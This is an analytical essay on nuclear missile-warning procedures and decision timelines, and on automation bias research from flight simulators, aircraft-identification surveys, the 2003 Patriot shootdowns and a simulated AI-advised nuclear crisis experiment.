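# Automation bias and human judgment under time pressure in nuclear crisis decisions

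## How a missile warning reaches a decision-maker, and how much time is left

Nuclear early-warning systems are networks of satellites, radars, computers and crews that detect missile launches and assess whether a country is under attack. The United States has run one since the early 1960s, and the Soviet Union began a major radar programme later that decade. The officers and leaders who rely on these systems cannot see incoming missiles themselves. They have a few minutes to judge a machine's assessment, using whatever they know about the machine's past errors. Some will rely on the assessment more than its accuracy warrants instead of doing their own checks, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Others will dismiss an assessment that turns out to be correct. Either mistake could be catastrophic, and a safeguard against one tends to make the other more likely.

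Much depends on procedure: who receives the warning, in what form, and how far the missiles have flown by then.

### From the sensor to the duty crew

The first sign of a ballistic missile launch is heat. The motor of a Russian intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) burns for four to seven minutes, and American infrared satellites detect the plume about one minute after launch, according to the timeline in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019). Bruce Blair was a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command for decades. The first satellites to do this job, the Defense Support Program, began flying in 1970. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force retired the last two in September 2026. A newer infrared constellation already does this work.

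Long-range radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain then detect the ICBM in mid-flight, ten to fifteen minutes after launch by Blair's estimate. Satellites detect heat, while radars detect radio waves bounced off the missile, so something that causes a false alarm in one will probably not cause one in the other. In 1960 a radar in Greenland generated an attack report from echoes off the moon, and an infrared satellite would not have confirmed it. American procedure therefore has a rule, called dual phenomenology, that two kinds of sensor working on different physical principles should confirm an attack before anyone treats it as real.

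Software processes the sensor data before it reaches the crew. After a run of false alarms, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the satellite system compares each infrared signature with those of earlier Soviet launches. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar signatures. Operators who set the system to ignore them risk missing a missile, but a system sensitive enough to catch every missile will swamp the crews with irrelevant detections. The senators called the balance "a continuing problem".

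The satellites and the radars that detected submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to four command posts: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the Pentagon's war room and its alternate in Maryland. The remaining radars fed only NORAD, whose computers analysed the data and passed on the result. An officer in Nebraska could therefore compare NORAD's analysis with some of the raw sensor data. That comparison helped crews reject the false attack displays of June 1980.

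People then assess the computers' output. By minute four, on Blair's timeline, the warning teams at NORAD and at Strategic Command, the successor to the Strategic Air Command, must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America. Besides the sensor data, analysts consider whether an attack makes sense given the international situation, according to *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress ordered from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre. When international tensions are low, this makes them more likely to doubt a warning, and they are usually right to. During a war or a severe crisis, they are more likely to believe a false alarm because they already half expect an attack.

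### The three conferences

In the system Hart and Goldwater examined, a warning went through three kinds of conference call, each with more senior people than the last.

A Missile Display Conference linked the duty officers at the four command posts, who reviewed the data together until NORAD's commander decided whether there was a threat. These calls were part of the daily routine. In 1979 the command posts held 1,544 for events that clearly posed no threat and 78 for events that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 and 69, respectively.

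If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a Threat Assessment Conference followed. It brought in senior figures such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and it could order first steps to help forces survive before anyone had established whether the warning was true. There were four of these conferences in the eighteen months. A decaying rocket body set off one, and a Soviet training launch of four submarine missiles set off another. The other two resulted from simulated attack data in NORAD's computers in November 1979 and a faulty chip in June 1980.

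The last level, the Missile Attack Conference, added the president. By October 1980 nobody had ever convened one.

These counts give a rough idea of the base rate, which is how often attacks occur, regardless of what any particular warning shows. The command posts evaluated 147 possible threats in a year and a half, and none was an attack, so an officer who assumed every alarm was false would have been right every time.

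Chambers and colleagues write that conference scripts have since become more conversational and less like an interrogation. They add that most of the senior advisers who would join such a call have had little exposure to the process.

### How many minutes remain

Blair's timeline covers a Russian ICBM attack in which the president decides to launch before the warheads arrive.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
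|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the plumes and transmit the data to the warning teams |
| 4 | The teams report their confidence: none, medium or high |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and dial in whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat, the response options and their consequences, and recommends one |
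| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles; the teams confirm the attack |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 22 | The president gives the order; the war room checks the president's identity and transmits; launch crews authenticate |
| 22 to 27 | American ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

By the time the president joins the call, someone else has already rated their confidence that the attack is real, and the briefing is largely about how to respond. Satellite data alone can prompt the call, with radar confirmation arriving sometime in the first five of the seven minutes for deliberation. A president who waits for both kinds of evidence might have only two minutes left.

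Published estimates of the decision time differ, partly because they count different things. Analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) give the president less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, counts only the time to weigh options after others have assessed the attack, and gives two or three minutes at best. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, assumed three to seven minutes, according to a memoir by Robert Gates quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The latest time at which the president could decide is fairly well established. A 1975 RAND report (published by the National Security Archive, 2019) estimated that Minuteman ICBMs would be at high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision.

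A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast may leave no time for a decision. Radars of the late 1960s gave three to seven minutes' warning of such a launch. Satellites add the short interval before the missile climbs into a radar's view, but by Blair's intervals, even ten minutes in total would run out just as the briefing ended. No public source gives a step-by-step timeline for this case comparable to Blair's. Hart and Goldwater said only that the flight could be shorter than the ICBM's thirty minutes, and that the first missiles to land could destroy a large part of the ground sensors and command posts. Cruise missiles fired from submarines may give no warning at all, since Blair thought the stealthy Russian ones would probably reach their targets undetected.

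Chambers and colleagues object to the idea that a president must order a launch before time runs out, arguing that a president may take as long as he or she likes and may decline to use nuclear weapons at all. They are right that the deadline is conditional. It applies only to a president who wants to fire the silo-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them, or who fears losing the means to give an order. Submarines on patrol can still retaliate after the warheads land.

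### Launch on warning and the Soviet alternative

Launch on warning means launching nuclear weapons on sensor evidence, before any attacking warhead has exploded. American planners wrote the option into the nuclear war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Chambers and colleagues point out that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on it. But those administrations have kept the capability, on the argument that an enemy has less reason to strike silos that might already be empty.

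The Soviet Union designed its procedure for handling missile warnings around waiting. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reconstructs the procedure mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, because there are almost no documents on the accidents themselves. The early-warning system classified an alarm as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. The alarm then passed through the command posts of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces to the General Staff, though some alarms probably went up the chain automatically. The General Staff's duty officer set up a conference call that almost certainly included the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.

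At this point, those three could send a preliminary command. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to execute a launch order, and the preliminary command opened the channels that would carry one. The General Staff then waited for proof of an attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Only then would the leadership decide whether to order a launch.

Podvig gives several reasons for this patience. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy the Soviet force in its silos. The Soviet Union had no forward radars like those in Greenland, so its leaders would not have had enough time to launch on warning, and satellites would have helped little. Soviet planners also needed few launchers to survive. Under the assumptions in one document, about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack and could still destroy 80 targets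 in the United States.

If the leaders waited, an attack might kill them before they could order a launch. The preliminary command therefore also empowered a reserve command post to order the launch if it confirmed nuclear explosions and the loss of both the leaders and the General Staff's command post. If the leaders had believed a false alarm and given the preliminary command, the reserve post still could not have ordered a launch until it confirmed those other conditions.

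Russia's position today is less clear. Its doctrine, approved in 2020 and widened in 2024, reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if it receives reliable data of a missile launch against it. Podvig thinks this may be meant to keep an attacker guessing, and suspects that the basic procedure has not changed.

Simple arithmetic shows why the choice of procedure matters so much to the person judging a warning. Let *p* be the probability that the warning is true, *M* the extra loss from waiting if it is, and *F* the harm done by acting if it is false. Acting is the better bet only when

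*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* / (1 − *p*) > *F* / *M*.

For the Soviet preliminary command, *F* was small, so leaders could reasonably send it on a doubtful alarm. For launch on warning, *F* is a nuclear war begun by mistake, and nobody can recall the missiles. *M* is mainly the loss of the silo-based missiles, since the submarines survive. If *F* were 99 times *M* (an invented ratio), the leader would need to be more than 99 percent sure that the attack was real, with less time to check than the other options allow.

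### Four outcomes

A warning can be true or false, and the people who receive it can believe it or not.

| | Believed | Disbelieved |
|---|---|---|
| **True warning** | Leaders can use the time that the warning bought | A miss: the attack arrives on forces and leaders who have not prepared |
| **False warning** | Anything from a needless alert to a nuclear launch against a country that has not attacked | The alarm ends as an entry in a log |

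People at each stage judge the warning separately and may believe it to different degrees. A duty officer may be convinced enough to send bomber crews to their aircraft while a general still doubts the warning. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged an alarm false, apparently after it had already gone up the chain of command. The table excludes attacks that no sensor reports, because they produce no warning to judge.

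Chambers and colleagues consider a massive American launch on a false warning extremely unlikely, because crews have caught every past false alarm before it required a presidential decision. They worry more that a president will misread a real conflict, or lack the confidence to act in time when action would have helped. The record of caught alarms is only partly reassuring. The people who received those alarms had good reason to expect peace, and the record includes no true warnings, so we cannot tell from it how often the same crews would have dismissed one.

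### Where AI now enters

American missile warning already uses machine learning at the stage where software turns infrared signals into detections. In September 2025 the Space Force accepted the second delivery of a ground system called FORGE for operations at the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado. An executive of SciTec, the company that developed its processing software, told Oxford (2025) that it has "AI/ML throughout the stack". This is a contractor's description of its own product, and it does not specify which judgments the learned components make. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery* describes the new software as more accurate, faster and more automated.

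Existing warning systems are semi-automated and still depend on human operators to interpret incoming data (Agahi 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). Elsewhere, the Pentagon uses AI for intelligence analysis and war planning and has begun using it to help secure nuclear command networks, though Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" to other uses. But the NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that AI used in intelligence and decision support could still shape how leaders interpret a warning, even if no AI touches the launch system.

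Other projects were still planned or in development when their sponsors described them. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was working on machine-learning software to filter out false missile tracks by speed, shape and altitude. In September 2026 senior US officers told Aviation Week that they see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield (*Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*).

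The most ambitious plan is the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine, for which the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit sought proposals that same month. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the software is meant to combine radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into "actionable, confidence-scored alerts". Those alerts could go to an analyst, to a human supervising an automated process, or directly to other machines. Peck discusses it mainly as an aid to missile defence, where operators must decide quickly which targets to fire scarce interceptors at, and where wasting an interceptor is a far less serious mistake than a mistaken nuclear launch.

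The Pentagon wants results displayed within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. In Blair's timeline, the satellites already transmit immediately, and people spend the minutes assessing the data, then finding and briefing the president. Faster software would recover little of that time, but it could change what the crew sees at minute four, when one member has to give an assessment of none, medium or high.

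## Why people defer to a machine's verdict

The crew member who gives that assessment can accept the software's output or check it against other evidence. Psychologists have studied this choice since the early 1990s, mostly by putting students and pilots in flight simulators, and have found that many of them stop checking.

### Over-reliance and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they act on the machine's wrong advice, as when an officer treats a false alarm as an attack even though another sensor shows nothing. They make an omission error when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when a crew overlooks a radar track that the software did not flag.

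Algorithm aversion, the opposite failing, is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than the alternative. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites earlier work in which people distrusted a normally reliable system after it had failed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the USS Vincennes as a military example. By that paper's account, the cruiser's crew rejected a correct identification by the ship's combat system before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

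Whether a person is biased depends on how accurate the machine is, and a bad outcome alone does not prove bias. Someone who always follows an adviser that is right 95 percent of the time will be wrong one time in twenty, but may have no better policy. An officer who doubts a missile warning because attacks are rare may be reasoning well. To demonstrate bias, an experimenter has to give people better evidence than the machine's advice and see whether they use it.

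### The flight-simulator experiments

Psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier worked with NASA in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to the agency, describes one of their experiments, which involved 80 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students also had an automated aid that was meant to announce these events and display the correct response. There were 100 events over eight sessions of about eight minutes each. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right.

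Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and 23 percent of these students followed all six, although the correct reading was on the same screen. They underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that it announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent.

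The aid still improved their overall score, from 84 correct responses to 89. An organisation that looked only at average performance would adopt the aid, and its staff would then make a kind of mistake that people working without the aid almost never made.

Professional pilots made the same errors. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had airline pilots fly a simulator in which some automated functions failed without warning, and the pilots missed about 55 percent of these failures. Every pilot who received a false engine-fire message shut the engine down, although the other engine instruments were normal. Many later remembered further signs of fire that the simulator had never shown. The fire result comes from a single event, and the pilots may have shut the engine down as a precaution, since an aircraft can fly without it. The false memories are harder to explain as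 caution. Because such memories occur, an operator's sincere report of having checked is weak evidence that the check happened.

Skitka ran 144 more students through the simulator, some alone and some in pairs, where the second student shared the monitoring while doing arithmetic problems. The pairs made as many errors as the individuals. Neither displaying "Verify" beside every instruction nor telling the students they must verify had any effect. Only teaching them about omission and commission errors beforehand helped. It cut the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omission errors.

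Officers in a missile-warning conference are trained, and some have their own sensor data, so the student result does not apply directly to them. But it suggests that the benefit of a conference comes more from the separate data than from the number of people.

### Why people stop checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and discussed three proposed causes. First, people prefer the least demanding way to reach a decision, and following an instruction is easier than reading four gauges. Second, they treat the machine as an authority and credit it with better analysis than their own. Third, sharing a task with a machine may diffuse responsibility, so that a person does less of the work, much as people in groups often leave work to one another.

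Parasuraman and Manzey argued that this list of causes omits attention. In their model, a reliable aid and a heavy workload lead operators to shift attention away from the evidence the aid already covers. Some stop looking at the gauges, and others look without taking in what they show. While the aid is right, skipping a check does no harm, so operators learn that checking is unnecessary and do it less. When the aid fails, they either miss an event it did not flag or follow a wrong instruction it gave. On this view, both errors come largely from the same lapse, which occurs in experts as well as novices and mainly when other tasks compete for attention.

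Skitka tested whether people defer to a computer because they credit it with special authority or because they fail to check other information. She gave 70 students a written scenario that supplied all the information they needed. A flight computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. The students knew how reliable each source was, and the reliability varied from question to question. If they had credited the computer with special authority, they would have favoured it when the two sources were equally reliable, but they showed no significant preference. When reliability differed, most chose the more reliable source. Two further scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power plant, also showed no general preference for the computer.

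This is good evidence that people can weigh a machine's output sensibly when they are shown the contrary evidence with a number attached. It does not rule out authority as a cause of deference in a real control room, where nobody supplies the numbers. Later experiments have also found that some people check the contrary evidence and then discount it.

Some evidence also supports diffused responsibility as an explanation. In the first simulator experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility, or that it made them more accurate, tended to make more errors (correlations between 0.44 and 0.66). But they answered after the session, so some may have been rationalising their behaviour. The airline pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempts to make pilots feel accountable had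 no significant effect.

The evidence for the effort explanation is weaker. Students with the aid did not find the task easier or follow the moving target better. If they withdrew attention from the gauges, they showed no sign of using it elsewhere.

Students in the power-plant scenario also preferred to act. The 61 students played a shift supervisor who had to choose between shutting down a reactor and leaving it running. They tended to follow whichever source called for a shutdown, computer or gauges, and this tendency was stronger if mistakenly leaving the reactor running could release radiation. A needless shutdown would cause a power cut lasting hours. In the car scenario, where the action was to pull over, the preference disappeared if the driver was in a dangerous neighbourhood. So these students were weighing the harm from acting against the harm from waiting, at least roughly. Sending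 bomber crews to their aircraft is like shutting down the reactor, a precaution that does relatively little harm if it proves needless, unlike a missile launch.

### Why steady accuracy makes failures harder to catch

People are worse at catching an aid's failures when it is nearly always right, although relying on such an aid usually leads to fewer errors in total. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid whose accuracy was constantly high than with one whose accuracy varied.

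Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had already shown how this develops. Their participants flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system watched for malfunctions. The system detected a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, while for others its performance alternated between good and poor every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant system had become much worse at noticing what it missed. People did well at watching for malfunctions when it was their only task.

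When a machine's accuracy varies, people continue to have a reason to check it. Each failure they notice restores some of the vigilance they lost during a run of successes, and a failure generally changes behaviour more than a success does. People don't get these reminders when accuracy is steady. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reproduces this pattern in a computer simulation of a learning operator. It also reproduces the benefit of handing the task back to the person from time to time, a remedy that works in experiments.

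People's tendency to miss the errors of a reliable aid doesn't make a less accurate aid better. Suppose, with invented figures, that one aid errs in 100 of 1,000 cases and its user catches 80 of the errors, while another errs once in 1,000 cases and its user misses it. The first aid lets through twenty errors and the second only one, so the second is better for most work. But in missile warning, one uncaught error could start a war, and an operator who has never seen the system fail is poorly prepared to catch it.

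The missile-warning crews of 1979 routinely reviewed harmless events, which gave them plenty of practice in telling a real launch from something else. Software that filters out such events would spare crews a great deal of work, but it would also take away much of that practice.

### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Most of the early experiments used American students or pilots, and none involved AI in the current sense. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea. Participants compared the wings and tail of a pictured aircraft with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They did five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

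In most rounds, an adviser then gave a view and the participant could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the advice was right in about half the cases, however the adviser was described.

People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice, and were more willing to do so when the adviser had been extensively tested. Among extensively tested advisers, they deferred most to a human, but they deferred more to an AI than to a human when the adviser was still in testing.

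Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people with some background in AI were the most likely to change an answer on its advice. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index. The predicted chance of changing an answer was 20 percent at the bottom of the index, 25 percent for people with some background, and 16 percent at the top. They interpret this as aversion among people who know nothing about AI, over-reliance among those who know a little, and better judgment among those who know a lot.

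The curve cannot support that reading, because it counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. A low rate among people with the most AI background could reflect sound scepticism or stubbornness. A separate analysis of people who did badly in practice provides better evidence. When those with little AI background changed an answer, they went from wrong to right only about half the time, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with the most background, which suggests that the latter group was more selective.

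Another problem is that participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have produced 2.5. It makes sense for someone who is guessing to accept advice from a system that has supposedly passed extensive tests. Many of the people who deferred may have had no judgment of their own to abandon, unlike Skitka's students, who could have read the gauges.

### Cadets and civilians

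Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer after advice | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| … adviser extensively tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
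| … adviser still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| … adviser an AI | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| … adviser a human | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Wrong AI advice followed, easier rounds | 143 of 1,592 | 20 of 516 |
| Right AI advice "rejected", easier rounds | 718 of 1,592 | 229 of 516 |

The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the young members of the public. Summary tables in the same paper put the rates at 14 percent for the cadets and 23 percent for the public, roughly double those reported elsewhere in the paper, but the gap between the groups is similar. The cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, and hardly at all to whether it was a human or an AI. The public group responded to neither. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets trust AI more appropriately, and suggest that military education and training in AI may be the reason, though they say they cannot prove it.

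The paper's counts of advice followed and rejected seem to cover every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, although the paper presents them as cases in which the AI contradicted it. Each person did five easier rounds, and an AI adviser appeared in four of the nine experimental conditions, so the expected number of such rounds is about 524 among the cadets and 1,560 among the public. The paper's counts add up to close to these figures, at 516 and 1,592.

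Since about half the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it in roughly 8 percent of the rounds where they received wrong advice, and the public in roughly 18 percent. This difference is real and fairly large, and the paper's regression gives almost the same figures.

By the same arithmetic, the 229 and 718 "rejections" are each about 90 percent of the rounds in which the AI's advice was right. Cadets who identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly in practice must often have had the right answer before they saw that advice, and keeping it did not mean rejecting the AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. Their finding that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias probably reflects how they counted.

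Skill could explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, because people who can read the wing shapes have less need of an adviser. The gap remains when the paper's regression controls for practice scores, which is evidence against skill as the whole explanation. But the scores are a crude measure of skill, because they come from five untimed rounds with two possible answers each. Differences in skill not reflected in the scores could still account for part of the gap.

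The same regression gives little support to the idea that AI training was the cause. If knowing about AI protected people, those who scored higher on the AI background index should have made fewer errors, and they did not. The public also answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets answered three years later, when they had probably seen AI make plausible mistakes. The cadets were Americans at a selective academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. A study of cadets and civilian students from the same country in the same year would remove several of these differences.

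It was sensible for the cadets to give more weight to an adviser that had passed more tests. But in this experiment the description of the adviser's testing had no connection with its accuracy, and those few words nearly doubled the rate at which the cadets changed their minds.

The experiment could not measure omission errors, since nobody had to notice an aircraft that the adviser had failed to mention.

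### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot's software classifies what its radar detects and can run an engagement largely by itself. It classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Both crews fired at what the software had classified as an incoming missile, so both cases look like commission errors.

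According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry (2004), *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire at a missile that appeared to be heading for them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They then fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The inquiry board criticised the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile as too broad and found that the crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats, with too little on identifying false alarms. The battery was operating on its own while its communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew could not easily consult the wider air picture.

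In *Patriot System Performance* (2005), the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, described the Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. That design suited a defence against heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot units faced nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would have produced about 41 false alarms, compared with nine real missiles. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

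Deference played a part in these deaths, but the army had built much of it into the job. Horowitz and Kahn likewise blame a chain of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisational habit of leaving the system on its automated settings. Kahn and colleagues argue that if commanders write procedures that require more trust in a system than its accuracy warrants, the fault is theirs, and an operator who obeys is not showing a bias of their own. The Tornado case fits that description better than it fits Skitka's experiments. Her students ignored gauges they knew to be right, but the Patriot crew had no comparable source. Their only independent check was the electronic query, and neither a missile nor a friendly aircraft with broken equipment would have answered it.

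## Experiments that put AI advice into a simulated nuclear crisis

Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* describes an undergraduate thesis experiment in which participants had to decide whether to strike another country with nuclear weapons. They had evidence to weigh against the software's output, which the Patriot crews almost entirely lacked.

The 113 participants worked through five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early-warning indicators. "No abnormalities" meant low risk, for example, while a sudden near-silence in communications, which could be a switch to secure channels before an attack, meant high risk. Participants had one minute and 45 seconds per crisis, or about four seconds per indicator, to estimate the chance that North Korea would launch and decide whether to strike first.

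Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment based on the same indicators. Participants believed it came from a language model trained on military and nuclear data, but Tao had manipulated it. The first four crises were practice, and after each one participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The AI's assessment roughly matched the outcome all four times for one group, but for the other it was badly wrong once, showing a high risk in a crisis that was plainly quiet.

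In the fifth crisis the indicators did not look alarming, but the AI estimated a 67 percent chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 3 of 34 | 8.8% |
| AI right in all four practice crises | 11 of 35 | 31.4% |
| AI wrong in one practice crisis | 4 of 44 | 9.1% |

The counts are inferred from the published rates and the total of 113, and they are the only whole numbers that fit both. They also reproduce the p-value Tao reports for comparing the bottom and top groups (0.967).

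### What eighteen launches can support

The reliable AI's advice probably raised the launch rate, but only 18 people launched in the fifth crisis, so "more than three times" is a very uncertain estimate of how much. The 95 percent confidence interval for the increase runs from about 3 to 40 percentage points. If the advice had made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between the first two groups would occur by chance about three times in a hundred, according to Fisher's exact test. With one fewer launch in the reliable-AI group, that figure would be six in a hundred, above the usual significance threshold of five.

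People with the reliable AI also gave significantly higher estimates of the chance of attack, which supports the result. This comparison uses everyone's answers rather than a handful of launches. Across the whole experiment, participants tended to launch once their own estimate passed about 61 percent, so anyone who adopted the AI's estimate of 67 percent would have been above that threshold. But the AI also recommended a strike, and no group saw the estimate without the recommendation, so either could have been responsible.

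It is less clear how much of this was bias. Four correct assessments out of four justify giving a system some credit, but not much, because a system that was right half the time would get all four right once in sixteen attempts. The AI had no information that the participants lacked, but they might have supposed that a specially trained model could find a pattern in 25 indicators that they had missed in under two minutes of looking.

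But people could believe the AI's figure and still decide against a strike. A 67 percent chance is odds of two to one, so by the inequality given earlier, striking is the better choice only if a mistaken strike does less than twice the harm of waiting through a real attack. Few people who worked that through would consider the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake that small. Of the 35 people with the reliable AI, 24 declined to launch, despite its perfect record and explicit recommendation.

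### Deference to machines or to advice

The design's main gap is that no group received the same advice from a person. Tao acknowledges that a credible human assessment might have swayed participants just as much, in which case automation bias would be the wrong explanation.

The aircraft experiment by Kahn and colleagues gives some reason to suspect this, since neither the cadets nor the young civilians deferred noticeably more to an AI than to a human. But identifying a wing shape in ten seconds is very different from judging a nuclear crisis, and neither group saw the adviser build up a track record.

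People also change their minds about nuclear strikes when no machine is involved. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes surveys by the psychologist Paul Slovic, the former nuclear strike adviser Daniel Post and colleagues, who asked Americans about using a nuclear weapon against Iran to save American troops. Many people who had refused to strike when offered one bomb chose to strike when offered two, picking the one expected to kill 100,000 civilians over the one expected to kill two million. In a separate experiment by the political scientist Sharon Weiner, more people declined to launch when the list of options explicitly included not launching.

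These surveys cannot fill the gap in Tao's design because they varied the list of responses, whereas Tao varied the threat assessment and always offered the choice not to launch. But they show that the wording of a briefing can easily change people's stated willingness to use nuclear weapons, so it is risky to attribute all of Tao's effect to the word "AI".

Tao's experiment did not compare AI advice with the same advice from a human. Its control group read the indicators alone, but nobody in a real warning system decides without advice. A command considering AI needs to know whether people accept a wrong assessment more readily from a machine than from an officer. If an intelligence analyst with the same record and the same 67 percent had also produced a launch rate of 31 percent, special rules for AI would not address the problem. It would be better to show leaders the underlying evidence,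 whoever is briefing them.

An extra group could test this, but it would need more people than Tao's groups. With about 35 people in each group, researchers could detect only a very large difference between the effects of human and machine advice.

### How far the result carries

Sixty-eight percent of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise. Seven percent had expertise in nuclear security and 9 percent had a military affiliation.

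The task also differed from missile warning. Participants used advance signs to predict whether North Korea would attack, while a NORAD crew uses sensor data to judge whether missiles are already in flight. The experiment is closer to an intelligence briefing during a crisis.

Participants could only strike or hold back, so the experiment could not record whether they would have put nuclear forces on alert. Tao's own account of the danger includes this middle course. Leaders who half believe a faulty assessment put their forces on alert, the other side sees an unprovoked escalation and responds, and the response then seems to confirm the assessment. An alert is a much easier decision than a launch, so a false assessment might cause alerts far more often than launches.

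Tao gives reasons why the effect could be smaller in a real crisis. If people defer to machines to save effort, they may make the effort when millions of lives depend on it. Senior decision-makers may be more sceptical of AI than the participants were, and more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons.

The reasons to expect more automation bias in a real crisis are at least as strong as the reasons to expect less. Stress, complexity and time pressure all make it harder to think independently. A real system might analyse thousands of indicators, too many for its user to read, whereas Tao's participants could at least try to read all of theirs. An operator might also have seen the system perform well for months or years, and by then a failure might no longer seem believable. The 31 percent figure is not a forecast of what officers or presidents would do. The finding that does carry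 over is that a short run of good results was enough to make some people act against evidence in front of them.

### One witnessed failure as training

The group that had seen the AI fail launched at almost the same rate as the group without advice. Tao concludes that the experience "inoculated" them against automation bias and recommends that operators practise with simulated failures. This fits the flight-simulator finding that people regain some vigilance each time they notice a failure.

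The counts are better evidence that the effect of the AI advice was reduced than that it was eliminated. If the two AI groups did not really differ, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But the comparison with the no-advice group is compatible with a launch rate anywhere from 15 percentage points lower to 14 points higher, so a substantial part of the effect could remain.

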